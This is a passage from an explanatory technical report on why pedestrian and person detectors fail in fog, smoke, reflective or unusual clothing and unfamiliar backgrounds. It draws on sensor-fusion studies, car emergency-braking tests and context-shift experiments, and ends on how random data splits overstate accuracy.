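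In fog, a weak lidar signal is poor evidence that nobody is there. The method therefore moves an unreliable sensor's ratio closer to 1, which means no evidence either way. In the example, raising the lidar ratio from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the odds to 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78%. One network computes a number from the part of the camera image around the possible pedestrian, and a small network for each sensor uses that number to correct the sensor's ratio. The number describes only that part of the image, so two people in the same patchy fog can receive different corrections.

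Venkatachalam and colleagues added artificial fog to the images and lidar data of KITTI, a collection of driving recordings. The table shows the AP for pedestrians in 1,497 test scenes, each at four levels of visibility.

| Visibility | Camera | Lidar | Fixed combination | Adjusted combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 75 m | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 50 m | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
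| 30 m | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| All together | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

The lidar detector lost more than half its AP between clear air and the thickest fog, while the camera detector lost about a seventh. The fixed combination beat either sensor alone at every fog level, so the lidar still helped. Adjusting the weights raised AP by another 0.02 in clear air and 0.07 in the two thickest fogs.

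The method's AP falls from 0.61 in clear air to 0.50 at a visibility of 30 m. The abstract reports a consistent 56% across fog levels, but that figure is the result for all levels together. Adjusting the weights makes better use of the information that remains, but it doesn't recover what both sensors have lost.

The networks also trained on the same three fog levels that appear in the test. Venkatachalam and colleagues leave real weather to future work, and the clean artificial fog may partly explain the camera's small loss. The method also uses the camera image to judge every sensor, so if a drop of water covers the lens, the network may compute a misleading correction for a lidar that works properly.

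Results from real weather are more encouraging for cars with additional sensors. Venkatachalam and colleagues cite SAMFusion, a 2024 system that weights data from a colour camera, lidar, radar and a gated near-infrared camera by distance and visibility. It improved AP for distant pedestrians in fog by 17.2 points. A gated camera sends out a flash and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. This excludes most of the light scattered back by nearer fog, which an ordinary camera records along with the person. But SAMFusion has to be trained as a whole, so adding a sensor or changing a detector takes much more work.

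### Smoke in a burning building

Black smoke from open flames contains soot, which absorbs most of the light that hits it, while fog droplets absorb hardly any. This makes *A* low in the formula, so a person fades into darkness instead of white. Smouldering materials produce paler smoke, which looks more like fog.

A small amount of soot in the air can limit a camera's view to a few metres. Fire engineers commonly assume that one gram of soot per cubic metre gives an extinction coefficient of about 8.7 per metre. At a tenth of that concentration, *β* is 0.87 per metre, so only 5% of the contrast remains at 3.4 m. Visibility is much lower than in ADAC's dense fog, and it may change within seconds, both in a room and on a road.

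Smoke also darkens the room. Suppose it has an extinction coefficient of 0.5 per metre, and the person is 2 m from the ceiling lamp and 5 m from the camera. The smoke lets 37% of the lamp's light reach the person and 8% of the light from the person reach the camera, so only 3% gets through both stretches. The person then has little contrast in an image that is also dark and noisy. A lamp mounted on the camera barely helps, because its light has to travel 5 m through the smoke each way, which leaves 0.7%.

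Smoke is rarely equally dense throughout a room. Visibility depends on the total amount of smoke between the person and the camera. Hot smoke rises and often forms a layer under the ceiling, with clearer air below. A ceiling camera sits inside this layer and may capture nothing of the room, while a camera at knee height can still show people's legs. A detector trained on whole upright people has difficulty recognizing legs alone. Training on partly hidden people could help with that, but not when smoke blocks the ceiling camera's entire view.

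Most training photographs of smoke are taken outside a burning building or before a room has filled with smoke, so they can misrepresent conditions inside a smoke-filled room. Adding uniform artificial smoke to training images would not reproduce the layers, moving patches and flickering flames found there.

### Sensors in smoke-filled rooms

In *Evaluation of Navigation Sensors in Fire Smoke Environments* (2014), Starr and Lattimer tested cameras, laser rangefinders (lidar), radar and other sensors for firefighting robots in dense, fairly cool smoke and in thinner, hotter smoke. Ordinary cameras and lidar failed as the smoke grew dense. Radar and long-wave infrared thermal cameras continued to work in much worse conditions.

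This is mostly because soot particles are much smaller than the wavelengths a thermal camera records (roughly 8 to 14 micrometres), and fine soot blocks less radiation at longer wavelengths. The extinction coefficient is roughly inversely proportional to wavelength. The table applies this approximation to a person 5 m away in smoke containing 0.1 g of soot per cubic metre.

| Sensor | Wavelength | Path through smoke | Signal left |
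|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 0.6 micrometres | 5 m | about 1% |
| Lidar | 0.9 micrometres | 10 m | about 0.2% |
| Thermal camera | 10 micrometres | 5 m | about 75% |

In smoke, a thermal camera has a large advantage over a visible-light camera because the person emits the radiation it detects, and smoke is nearly transparent to that radiation. The advantage is much smaller in dense fog, where many droplets are about as large as the wavelengths of thermal radiation or larger, and so scatter it too.

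Heat can also hide people from a thermal camera. Hot smoke emits radiation, which the camera records on top of the radiation from the person. If the walls warm to the temperature of a person's clothes, the outline disappears, and training the detector cannot recover it from that image. In a still hotter room, the outline may become clear again with its brightness reversed, so that the person appears dark against bright walls.

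Flames can also reduce the contrast between a person and the background in a thermal image, depending on the camera's settings. Most thermal cameras adjust the displayed temperature range to the scene. If a flame increases the width of that range from 60°C to 600°C, a person 10°C warmer than the wall differs from it by about 4 grey levels out of 255, instead of about 42. The sensor may have measured the difference accurately, but converting the measurements to an ordinary picture removes most of it. A detector that receives the original temperature values can avoid this loss.

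### Thermal images and detectors trained on colour photographs

A COCO-trained detector learns from colour photographs, in which brightness depends on how surfaces reflect light. In a thermal image, brightness depends mainly on temperature. A bare face is bright, a thick coat may be almost as dark as the wall, and printed patterns and colours do not show. Edges are often soft, and cheaper cameras have few pixels. Glass blocks and reflects long-wave infrared, so a person behind a window is invisible and a person in front of it may appear twice.

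A detector trained on visible-light images can still find some people in thermal images, because the outline of the body usually remains. But thermal images are a large distribution shift from its training data, so it can miss people the camera has captured clearly. Switching to a thermal camera therefore solves the information loss caused by fog and smoke, but the detector needs further training.

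Training a detector on thermal images can work very well. *LLVIP* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) presents 15,488 pairs of visible and thermal images, mostly of very dark street scenes. After training on images of each kind, the detector YOLOv5 reached an AP of about 91 on the visible images and 97 on the thermal ones. The scenes contain no smoke, so these figures show only that an ordinary detector can learn to use thermal images, not how many people it would find in a fire.

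In a fire, people may crawl under the smoke or lie unconscious on the floor. The drone tests in *Archangel* showed that a detector can perform very badly on people lying down if its training images lack them. Firefighters also wear insulating suits, helmets and breathing equipment, which change their outline and temperature pattern. A detector trained on pedestrians in thermal street scenes has been trained on few examples of such postures or equipment.

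*A Deep Learning Framework for Detection of Targets in Thermal Images to Improve Firefighting* (Bhattarai and Martínez-Ramón, 2020) describes neural networks trained on thermal footage from firefighters' own cameras. The networks learned to recognize people and other important objects so that the system could point them out during an operation. Footage from training exercises has the right camera, clothing and viewpoint, but the exercises usually take place in a few buildings under controlled conditions. A high score on such footage may overstate how well the system works in an unfamiliar house, just as overhead detectors trained in a few rooms did worse in new places.

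Radar can supplement the thermal camera when hot smoke or flames interfere. Kim, Starr and Lattimer (2015) combined radar with a pair of thermal cameras on a firefighting robot to measure distances through smoke. Radar's resolution is too coarse to show a person's outline, but it can detect that something is there. It can also detect the small chest movements of a person breathing if the robot holds still and other moving objects don't mask the signal.

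## Reflective and other unfamiliar clothing

Firefighters, police officers and road workers wear clothes with retroreflective strips, which send light back towards its source. Drivers sit close to their own headlights, so the strips look bright to them from far away. In IIHS trials, however, such strips kept the emergency braking of two out of three cars from responding to a pedestrian at all.

### Four outfits on a dark track

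In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car approached a crosswalk at 25 mph (40 km/h) while an adult dummy crossed from either the near or the far side of the road. In these same trials, more light helped the CR-V and the CX-5 but made no difference to the Forester.

The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a retroreflective running jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with retroreflective strips 3 cm wide. The strips were on the shoulders, elbows, forearms, waist, knees and calves, according to Auto.cz's *Automatické nouzové brzdění má problém s reflexními prvky, říká studie*. People can recognize a walking person from the movement of the joints alone, so strips in these places help drivers identify a pedestrian quickly.

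The average light level at the crosswalk was 0, 10 or 20 lux, and the cars used their low beams. Kidd and Spivey tested each car in 26 combinations of clothing, lighting and direction, including two extra tests on high beams. They planned up to three runs for each combination but stopped after two if the car had clearly failed or succeeded both times, for a total of 167 runs. The table shows the average reduction in speed on low beams, with both directions combined, so each figure is based on about four runs.

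| Car | Road lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Black with strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
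| Subaru | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for the dummy in black, to about 4 mph on average. When the testers added reflective strips to the same clothes, it didn't slow at all. The car, its initial speed and the lighting were unchanged, so the strips must have caused the difference. Neither the Mazda nor the Honda slowed for the dummy with strips at any lighting level, in roughly a dozen runs each, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

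Chance could explain some of the smaller differences. The Honda slowed by 95% for white clothes at 10 lux but only 62% at 20 lux, and with so few runs, one or two poor ones could produce that gap. The averages also don't show how often the cars hit the dummy. The Mazda hit it in 88% of its 59 runs and the Honda in 84% of its 55, although many of these collisions happened at reduced speed. The Subaru hit it once in 53 runs, when the dummy wore reflective strips.

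At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by only 32% for the dummy in white, even though white fabric reflects many times as much light as black fabric. A shortage of light therefore can't explain its results for white clothes.

AAA also found large differences between cars in its 2025 night tests, which used the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance workers wear. The clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*.

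### Six cars, a vest and a school bag

In October 2026, ADAC reported on a night test of six cars: a Mercedes CLA, a Tesla Model Y, a BYD Seal, a Hyundai Tucson, a Dacia Duster and an Opel Astra. All six stopped for an adult dummy in an ordinary warning vest. When the dummy wore the standard reflective workwear of builders, paramedics and police officers, almost all the cars detected it far too late or not at all. All six also detected a child dummy in dark clothes, but almost all failed when that dummy wore reflective clothing and carried a school bag.

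The Mercedes was the exception, detecting the child in reflective clothing even when the child ran into the road from behind a parked car. With the workwear, however, it warned too late or braked without fully avoiding the collision, according to Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht*.

ADAC first found the highest speed at which each car could avoid hitting dummies without reflective clothing in the dark. It then changed the dummies' clothes and repeated the scenario at that speed. Because each car had already avoided a collision under otherwise similar conditions, the failures are hard to attribute to darkness or speed.

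But the results can't be used to rank the cars. Suppose one car can avoid the dummy in dark clothes at up to 60 km/h and another only at up to 30 km/h, and both fail with the workwear. Both would get the same result, even though the first car might still stop for the workwear at 40 km/h, which would make it the better of the two.

Testing a car at its limit is also strict, because even a short delay in braking causes a collision. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h and normally stops just short of the dummy would hit it at about 29 km/h if it started braking 0.3 seconds later. At a lower speed, some of the cars that reacted late might have stopped in time, but this is less likely for the cars that didn't react at all.

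Six cars are a small sample. In *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, by the news agency dpa-AFX, ADAC's spokesman said that the results can't simply be applied to other cars. But he suspected that cars with the same systems would have similar problems, especially other models from the same group of manufacturers.

### Overexposure, broken outlines and low reflectors

The outfits in the two tests differ in how much of the body reflects light and whether the legs have reflectors. These differences help in judging the possible explanations.

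| Outfit | Reflectors on the legs | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| Warning vest (ADAC) | No | All six stopped |
| Workwear (ADAC) | Yes | Almost all failed |
| Retroreflective jacket (IIHS) | No | Honda never slowed, Mazda slowed by 53% to 62%, Subaru always stopped |
| Strips on black clothes (IIHS) | Yes | Honda and Mazda never slowed, Subaru stopped in all runs but one |

Reflective material may be bright enough to overexpose the pixels that show it. Suppose a camera pixel can hold 10,000 photons, and collects 40 if it shows black cloth and 80 if it shows the road behind it. A reflective strip that returns 500 times as much light as the cloth would produce 20,000 photons, so it would appear pure white. The pixels that show the cloth and the road would be unaffected. At 20 m, a 3 cm strip may be only about two pixels wide, so overexposure by itself removes very little of the person.

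The reflective strips could do more harm indirectly if their light scatters inside the lens or causes the camera to shorten its exposure, as light from a bright lamp can. The black clothes would then be harder to detect, though a detector that combines many pixels could still have enough evidence to detect the person.

The Mazda slowed by more than half for the jacket and not at all for the strips. This suggests that overexposure wasn't its main problem, because the jacket reflects light over a much larger area and should have caused more trouble than the strips. The Honda failed with both, so overexposure may still be the cause in that car.

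A broken outline fits the Mazda's results better. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the reflective strips may divide a complete human form into separate segments. A person in black on a lit road is one connected dark shape, but the strips add short, bright bars whose edges are stronger than those between the clothes and the road. A detector that has learned to respond to whole bodies might not give any group of bars a high enough score to detect a person. Movement could reveal that the bars belong to someone walking, but only if the software compares several frames.

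The jacket, by contrast, leaves the trunk and arms as one large shape. This could explain why the Mazda did better with it, but then the Honda should have done better too. Perhaps the bright jacket above black trousers looked like a trunk without legs, and the two cars' detectors differ in how much they depend on legs to detect a person.

Kidd and Spivey wondered whether strips would be less harmful on the bright fabric that road workers usually wear, because the rest of the body would be easier to detect. ADAC's results for standard workwear are discouraging, but it tested different cars, so its results don't show whether bright fabric would help the Honda or the Mazda detect the wearer.

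ADAC's experts suspect that reflectors close to the ground, for example on work trousers or a child cyclist's clothes, confuse the systems. Many other objects have low reflectors, such as marker posts, traffic cones and parked cars. Braking for all of them would be dangerous, so a carmaker has good reason to train its software to ignore small bright objects near the ground. The same training could make the software ignore a person's legs and give the whole person a lower detection score.

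This would explain why the cars stopped for the vest but not for the workwear, and why the Mazda slowed for the jacket but not for the strips. However, strips on trousers also break up the outline of the legs, which could have caused the misses instead of the low position of the reflectors. The Honda failed with the jacket, so at least one car can miss a pedestrian who isn't wearing low reflectors.

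A shortage of suitable training images could underlie both explanations. Road workers and paramedics make up a small share of the pedestrians a car encounters at night, so a detector's training data may include few of them. Carmakers also have little incentive to collect more images if the official tests never include clothes like theirs. IIHS dresses its standard adult and child dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that the strict requirements meant to make dummies look human to a car's sensors may lead carmakers to design their systems too narrowly.

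### Is the software at fault?

ADAC concludes that the problem apparently lies less in the hardware than in how the software classifies road users, and expects that updates could fix it in many cars. The Mercedes succeeded with the child, and the other cars detected the child in dark clothes, which supports this conclusion. Some of the six cars had only cameras and some had cameras and radar, according to Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí*, so the problem isn't limited to one type of sensor.

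This is still an inference, and according to Auto.cz, ADAC didn't identify the cause for any individual car. The Mercedes's success shows that detection is possible with its camera, exposure control and radar, but another car's camera may have recorded a worse image. Kidd and Spivey write that the cars in their study may have had inadequate hardware or detection software that was too brittle.

The most direct test would use images recorded by the car's own camera during a failed run. Engineers could brighten the images and show them to a human viewer. They could also train a detector on other images of people in reflective clothing, then run it on the images from the failed run. If the new detector found the dummy, the camera must have recorded enough information to detect it. A carmaker could also update only the software and repeat the test in the same car. If the car then stopped, the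 old software was at fault.

Changing the clothes would help show what confuses the software. Matt white strips in place of the reflective ones, in the same shape, would still break up the outline but would be far less likely to overexpose the image. If the car still failed, overexposure would probably not be the cause. Covering only the leg strips would test whether low reflectors matter, and a second run with only the leg strips showing would make the result more convincing.

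As in ADAC's fog tests, a car's braking is only indirect evidence of what its detector found. A car that drives into the dummy at full speed may have detected it but failed to predict that it would cross the car's path. The carmaker could check the car's internal data to see whether the detector drew a box around the dummy and what label and score it gave the box.

### Coats, bags and umbrellas

There is little evidence on other clothing. Some of the most useful comes from a Canadian test track, where engineers dressed the standard dummies in winter clothing. They ran over 1,000 tests with 13 cars from model years 2019 to 2021, but each comparison below used only three to five cars. As ADAC did later, they generally tested each car at the highest speed at which it had avoided the standard dummy, and repeated each test about five times.

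| Dummy | Additions | Cars | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Hat and dark jacket | 4 | Two did about as well or better, two hit the dummy more often |
| Adult | Hat, dark jacket and bag | 3 | Two always stopped, one never did |
| Adult | Hat, dark jacket, bag and umbrella | 5 | All hit the dummy more often |
| Child | Hat and pink jacket | 3 | All warned at about the same time as before |
| Child | Hat, blue jacket and backpack | 5 | Four warned later, and the fifth avoided the dummy only once in six runs |

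The umbrella and the child's backpack had the largest effects. The engineers pointed out that these also changed the dummy's outline the most. They found no significant effect of colour, but with so few runs they could easily have missed a small one. Colour can matter a great deal at night, as the Honda's response to white clothes at 10 lux shows.

ADAC's test of the child added reflective clothing and a school bag together, so given the backpack result, some of the cars might have failed even without reflectors. From the side, a bag makes the child's back look much deeper and partly hides the shape of the torso. To separate the two effects, testers would need to try a child in dark clothes with the same bag, and a child in reflective clothing without it.

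The car that hit the adult dummy with the bag in all five runs warned earlier than it had for the standard dummy, so its system must have detected something in time in at least some of those runs. The bag evidently affected the decision to brake, or the braking itself, more than it affected detection. If the engineers had recorded only collisions, they would probably have concluded that the car had failed to detect the dummy.

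### Long garments, protective suits and camouflage

Controlled comparisons are hard to find for rain capes, floor-length robes and full protective suits, all of which change a person's outline. A robe or cape hides the gap between the legs, and a loose hood can merge the head with the shoulders. Protective suits may also cover the face and hair, which a detector can use when the person is close. The Canadian results suggest that such garments would cause more trouble than an unusual colour, but they can't be used to derive a miss rate. The effect would also depend on the training images, so a detector trained on images from a city where many people wear long robes should have less difficulty with them than one trained on photographs that show mostly trousers.

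Clothes that match the background weaken a person's outline without changing its shape. Suppose that in daylight a jacket gives 4,000 photons per pixel and the plain wall behind it gives 4,200. The difference of 200 is 2.2 times the noise when comparing two single pixels, and 22 times the noise when the detector averages 100 pixels on each side of the outline. The image therefore contains plenty of evidence that a detector that misses the person could learn to use.

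With a thousandth of the light, the figure for 100 pixels falls to 0.4, and the jacket can't be distinguished from the noise. A coat half as bright as the road still reaches 7 at that light level. So the same clothes can cause a misreading by day and a loss of information at night.

Clothing is easier to distinguish from a plain wall than from leaves. The brightness of leaves varies by much more than 5% from one spot to the next, so averaging over a patterned camouflage jacket in front of a hedge may reveal no clear difference between the two. The detector then has to rely on the face, the hands or small breaks in the pattern. The same jacket may stand out clearly against the asphalt of a city street.

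Published scores rarely separate this effect from others. WEPDTOF, the varied collection of overhead videos, includes people who blend into their surroundings, but also many who are small or partly hidden, so its scores can't be used to estimate the effect of clothing. (Some researchers also design printed patterns to defeat detectors on purpose, whereas ordinary clothes cause misses by accident.)

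### What the rules leave out

The European Union's 2019 revision of its General Safety Regulation made emergency braking with pedestrian and cyclist detection compulsory, according to ADAC. Blick's *Notbremsassistenten versagen bei Warnkleidung* reports that new cars in the EU and Switzerland have needed emergency braking since 2024, and that it has also had to detect pedestrians and cyclists since the summer of 2026. According to dpa-AFX, the pedestrian requirement has applied to all newly registered cars since July 2026.

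The law doesn't require cars to detect people in reflective clothing, and Euro NCAP doesn't test whether they do. Auto.cz reports that Euro NCAP's standard tests don't vary the pedestrian's clothes, even after the 2026 revision. A car can therefore meet its legal requirements and earn a good rating even if it fails to brake for a paramedic in reflective clothing at an accident.

The Honda CR-V performed much worse with reflective clothing than its rating would suggest. Before 2024, IIHS rated pedestrian braking separately for day and night, and the CR-V earned "advanced", the second-best grade, at night. In the clothing trials, it never slowed for the reflective jacket or the strips. Kidd and Spivey recommend that testing organizations add outfits that change the dummy's shape and how conspicuous it is. That would give carmakers a reason to collect the missing training images, although they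 could prepare only for the new outfits unless the testers varied them.

In its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Änderung der VO (EU) 2019/2144 zur Steigerung der allgemeinen Sicherheit von Fahrzeugen* (2024), ADAC seeks stricter requirements for the emergency braking that is already compulsory. After the clothing test, it also called on manufacturers to improve their systems quickly.

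### Why ADAC still recommends reflective clothing

ADAC advises pedestrians, especially children, to keep wearing reflective clothing in the dark because it makes them much more visible to drivers. ADAC considers this benefit far greater than the risk that emergency braking will react too late or not at all. An attentive driver can slow down or steer around the person long before the emergency system would have to act.

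Familienportal.NRW's *Good visibility through the dark season*, citing the ADAC Foundation, says that a person in the dark is visible from 25 m away in dark clothes, 40 m in light clothes and 140 m in reflective clothing. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 25 m in 1.8 seconds and 140 m in about 10 seconds. It needs around 40 m to stop, including the driver's reaction time, so a driver who first notices a person in dark clothes at 25 m can't stop in time.

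Dagens PS's *Livsfara* describes a Finnish review of 23 pedestrians without reflectors who died in darkness or twilight. Investigators judged that reflectors would probably have prevented nine of the deaths. The sample was small and the judgement was made after the fact, but no comparable evidence suggests that reflective clothing causes deaths by confusing automatic emergency braking systems.

Automatic emergency braking has a negligible effect on unlit roads, so pedestrians there would gain little by not wearing reflectors to help the car's software detect them. These are also the roads where drivers most need the reflectors to see pedestrians.

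## Unfamiliar backgrounds and places

A detector can miss a person whose patterned jacket blends into a hedge. It can also miss someone who stands out clearly from the background, if it has learned to associate people with other surroundings. The best-known early study of this second problem used wild animals.

### Wildlife cameras in new places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed that a commercial image-labelling service recognized a cow in a pasture but gave cows on a beach labels such as "water" and "seashore". They measured this effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take pictures when something warm or moving passes. Each camera's background barely changes.

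They chose 20 locations in the American Southwest with largely the same species, and 57,868 images. The models trained on images taken at ten locations on even days. One test used images from the same ten locations on odd days, and another used images from nine new locations. (The last location helped to decide when to stop training.)

| Task | Measure | Known locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|---|
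| Name the animal in the whole image | Error | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Name the animal in a cropped image | Error | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Draw a box around the animal, single images | mAP | 77.1 | 70.2 |
| Draw a box around the animal, best of each burst | mAP | 84.8 | 84.1 |

The classifiers made more than twice as many errors in new places, but the detector lost only 7 points. It lost less than one point when it could use its most confident box from a burst of up to five pictures. Telling an animal from its background probably transfers to new places more easily than telling a bobcat from a cat, and a person detector's task is more like finding an animal against its background.

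Cropping the images removed most of the background and halved the accuracy gap between known and new places, from 22 points to 11. The rest of the gap may come from the lighting, the camera or the background left inside the crop. Training on all the images from the ten known places, rather than a quarter of them, raised accuracy on cropped images from new places only slightly, from 80.6% to 83.4%.

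The problem in these older results persists. Beery, Morris and Yang reported in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region because both the backgrounds and the species are new. They proposed using one general detector to find animals everywhere and a classifier, trained on a smaller set of labelled images, to identify the species in the new region. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) still uses a separate detector and classifier for British wildlife, and *WildIng* (2026) still uses the 2018 images to test how well models transfer between continents.

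### How surroundings become a cue

Training does not teach a detector to ignore a person's surroundings. Each layer of the network combines neighbouring values from the layer before, so the final score for a person depends on an area of the image much larger than the person. If pavements and bicycles often appear next to people in the training photographs, the network makes fewer errors during training by using those objects to detect people.

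A picture's background can help a classifier identify the object in it. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on pictures with the object removed. The classifiers still chose the right class out of nine for about 40% to 50% of ordinary pictures, compared with 11% for guessing.

Bayes' rule shows how this helps a detector. Suppose that half of the upright shapes on pavements in the training photographs are people, but only one in fifty of those in open fields. Suppose also that a person is three times as likely as another upright shape to produce a given blurred image, and 1,000 times as likely to produce a given sharp one. The table shows the probability that the figure is a person in each case.

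| Figure | On a pavement | In a field |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 75% | 6% |
| Sharp | 99.9% | 95% |

Training pushes a network's scores in the same direction as this calculation, although the network doesn't carry it out explicitly. With a threshold of 50%, the network detects the blurred person on the pavement but misses the same person in the field. This is sensible where people are rare in fields, but it causes many misses on a farm where people work in the fields every day. Relying on the background also causes false detections on pavements, where a post that looks just like the blurred person gets the same 75%.

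### Changing only the background

Researchers can test how background affects a detector by cutting an object out of a photograph and pasting it onto another background. The object's pixels stay nearly the same, so if the detector now misses it, the miss is usually the detector's error, unless the new background hides the object's outline.

Cutting and pasting also leaves rough edges and mismatched lighting, which could cause errors on their own. To separate the two effects, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto two backgrounds, one from another picture of the same class and one from a picture of a random class. Both versions have the same editing flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them shows the effect of the background. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, after two kinds of training. The nine test classes did not include people.

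| Training | Unedited | Same-class background | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet, a large photo collection | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| Only the nine test classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |

Both models lost about 20 points between the unedited pictures and those with random backgrounds. The first model lost 14 of those points on edited pictures whose background class still matched, so only 6 came from changing the class. For the second model, 14 points came from changing the class. Without the matching-background pictures as a control, an experiment would have overstated the first model's dependence on background more than threefold.

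Newer classifiers show the same weakness. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 of them on objects pasted onto different backgrounds. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related ones. They also examined one model that divides an image into patches, and found that in some of its errors, many patches still indicated the right object. Using the patches to correct the answer recovered up to 5.7 points, but they measured this on the same images they had used to develop the correction.

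The most thorough test of detectors is *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026). It used 1,079 COCO photographs, each with a single labelled object from one of 30 classes, including people, and pasted each object onto 30 backgrounds. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, five detectors trained on COCO missed between 90% and 227% more objects than in the original photographs. These increases are relative, so a detector that missed 5 in 100 objects in the original photographs would miss about 10 to 16 on the new backgrounds.

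Zlotnikov and colleagues also measured how often each kind of object normally occurs in each kind of scene, and sorted the object-scene pairs into five groups by how well they fit. In a related test on photographs with any number of objects, they counted how many pasted objects still got a well-placed box, including boxes with very low scores.

| Fit between object and background | Change in objects with a box | Change in score where a box remained |
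|---|---|---|
| Worst | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Middle | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Best | −9.9% | −0.6% |

The middle group went through the same editing as the worst group but lost few boxes, so rough edges can explain only a small part of the loss. Five ways of blending the objects into their backgrounds also gave similar patterns. To explain the odd results for the best-fitting scenes, Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that in familiar scenes the detectors rely on objects having a particular size, position and lighting, which pasted objects often lack.

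The same pattern appeared in unedited COCO photographs, where the detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the group that fit their surroundings worst than in the middle group. This rules out editing as the cause, but objects in unusual places may also be smaller or more hidden.

An earlier study, *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021), appears to contradict these results, but it compared only boxes that a COCO-trained detector found both before and after the background changed, so it left out objects that had lost their box. The scores of the matched boxes barely changed, and the study concluded that the detector made no use of the background. Zlotnikov and colleagues also found almost unchanged scores wherever a box remained. Lowering the confidence threshold therefore recovers only some of the missed objects, because many have no box at all.

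None of these experiments gives a separate figure for people. COCO shows people in many different places, so the effect on them may be smaller than the average over 30 classes. The effect is probably larger for distant people, who appear small in the image. When Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced backgrounds with blurry random patterns, 22% of small objects were no longer detected, compared with 8.4% of all objects.

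### People who aren't there

The number of false boxes fell by between 33% and 61% in the main *ContextShift* test, but this is not evidence that new places cause fewer false detections. Zlotnikov and colleagues chose backgrounds without detectable objects, so there was less to trigger a false box. Real places contain things a detector can mistake for a person, such as bushes, posts and coats.

*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) describes a detector that found 84% of the people in a set of mountain search exercises, with a precision of 79%. Manzini and Murphy then ran it on 18,759 frames from a real search for a missing person. It missed members of the search team, labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people, and gave no useful lead. The real footage also had different camera angles and dense trees, so the background wasn't the only change.

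Venkat and Anjali measured how false detections vary between places. They trained YOLO11n, a small standard detector, on mountain search images and chose a confidence threshold that allowed 0.5 false boxes per image at one location. At new locations, the same threshold produced 0.87 false boxes per image in one run and 1.70 in another.

Posters and mannequins cause false detections because they look like people. *Enhancing Border Security and Countering Terrorism Through Computer Vision* (2023) reports that, in a small informal test, a face detector marked faces printed on clothes as real ones. A detector that ignored a figure's surroundings would make this kind of mistake more often, since the frame of a poster or the shop window around a mannequin shows that the figure is not a real person.

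A coat on a stand in a hallway combines both cases, because it has roughly the outline of a person and is in a place where people often stand. Published error rates for coats and mannequins are hard to find. With a fixed camera, even one such object can produce a false box in every frame, which at one frame per second adds up to 86,400 a day. Blocking out that part of the image stops the false boxes but also hides anybody who stands there.

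### When context helps

Context is useful evidence, and a detector that ignored it would do worse in many ordinary scenes. A small blurred figure on a pavement probably is a person, and in the example above, the pavement raises its score above the threshold. The paper on natural adversarial objects describes the opposite mistake, in which a detector labelled a shark as an aeroplane despite the water around it.

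Xiao and colleagues tested what happens when a model can't learn from context. They trained classifiers on equally many images of three kinds.

| Training images | Accuracy, unedited images | Accuracy, random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.0% | 53.6% |
| Objects pasted onto same-class backgrounds | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Objects pasted onto random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.5% |

Training on images with random backgrounds raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 18 points and lowered it on unedited images by 13. Training on objects pasted onto matching backgrounds also lowered accuracy on unedited images, by 11 points, so most of the 13-point drop came from the editing. The loss of context accounts for only about 2 points.

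These objects were mostly large and clear. Ignoring the background should reduce accuracy more for people who are far away, half hidden or blurred, because their own pixels carry less information. This applies only if the new place resembles the training photographs. If people there appear in different surroundings, relying on the background makes detection worse.

Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a YOLO detector on all of COCO's ordinary training photographs plus about 11,000 with swapped backgrounds. On ordinary test photographs, it missed 10.1 objects per hundred images instead of 12.3. It also drew 36% more boxes, far more than the newly found objects can account for, so some of the extra boxes were probably false. The gain on swapped backgrounds was small, with average AP across the backgrounds rising from 35% to 39% of the detector's AP on ordinary photographs.

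### Why a random split overstates performance

A detector that has memorized its training places seems accurate when it is tested on images from the same places. Suppose a fixed camera records one frame per second, and a developer randomly puts 80% of the frames in the training set and 20% in the test set. For a typical test frame, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that the frame just before or just after it is in the training set. The detector has then been trained on almost the same picture, with the same person, clothes and background. It can score well by recognizing the empty room and marking whatever differs from it, which is useless in another room.

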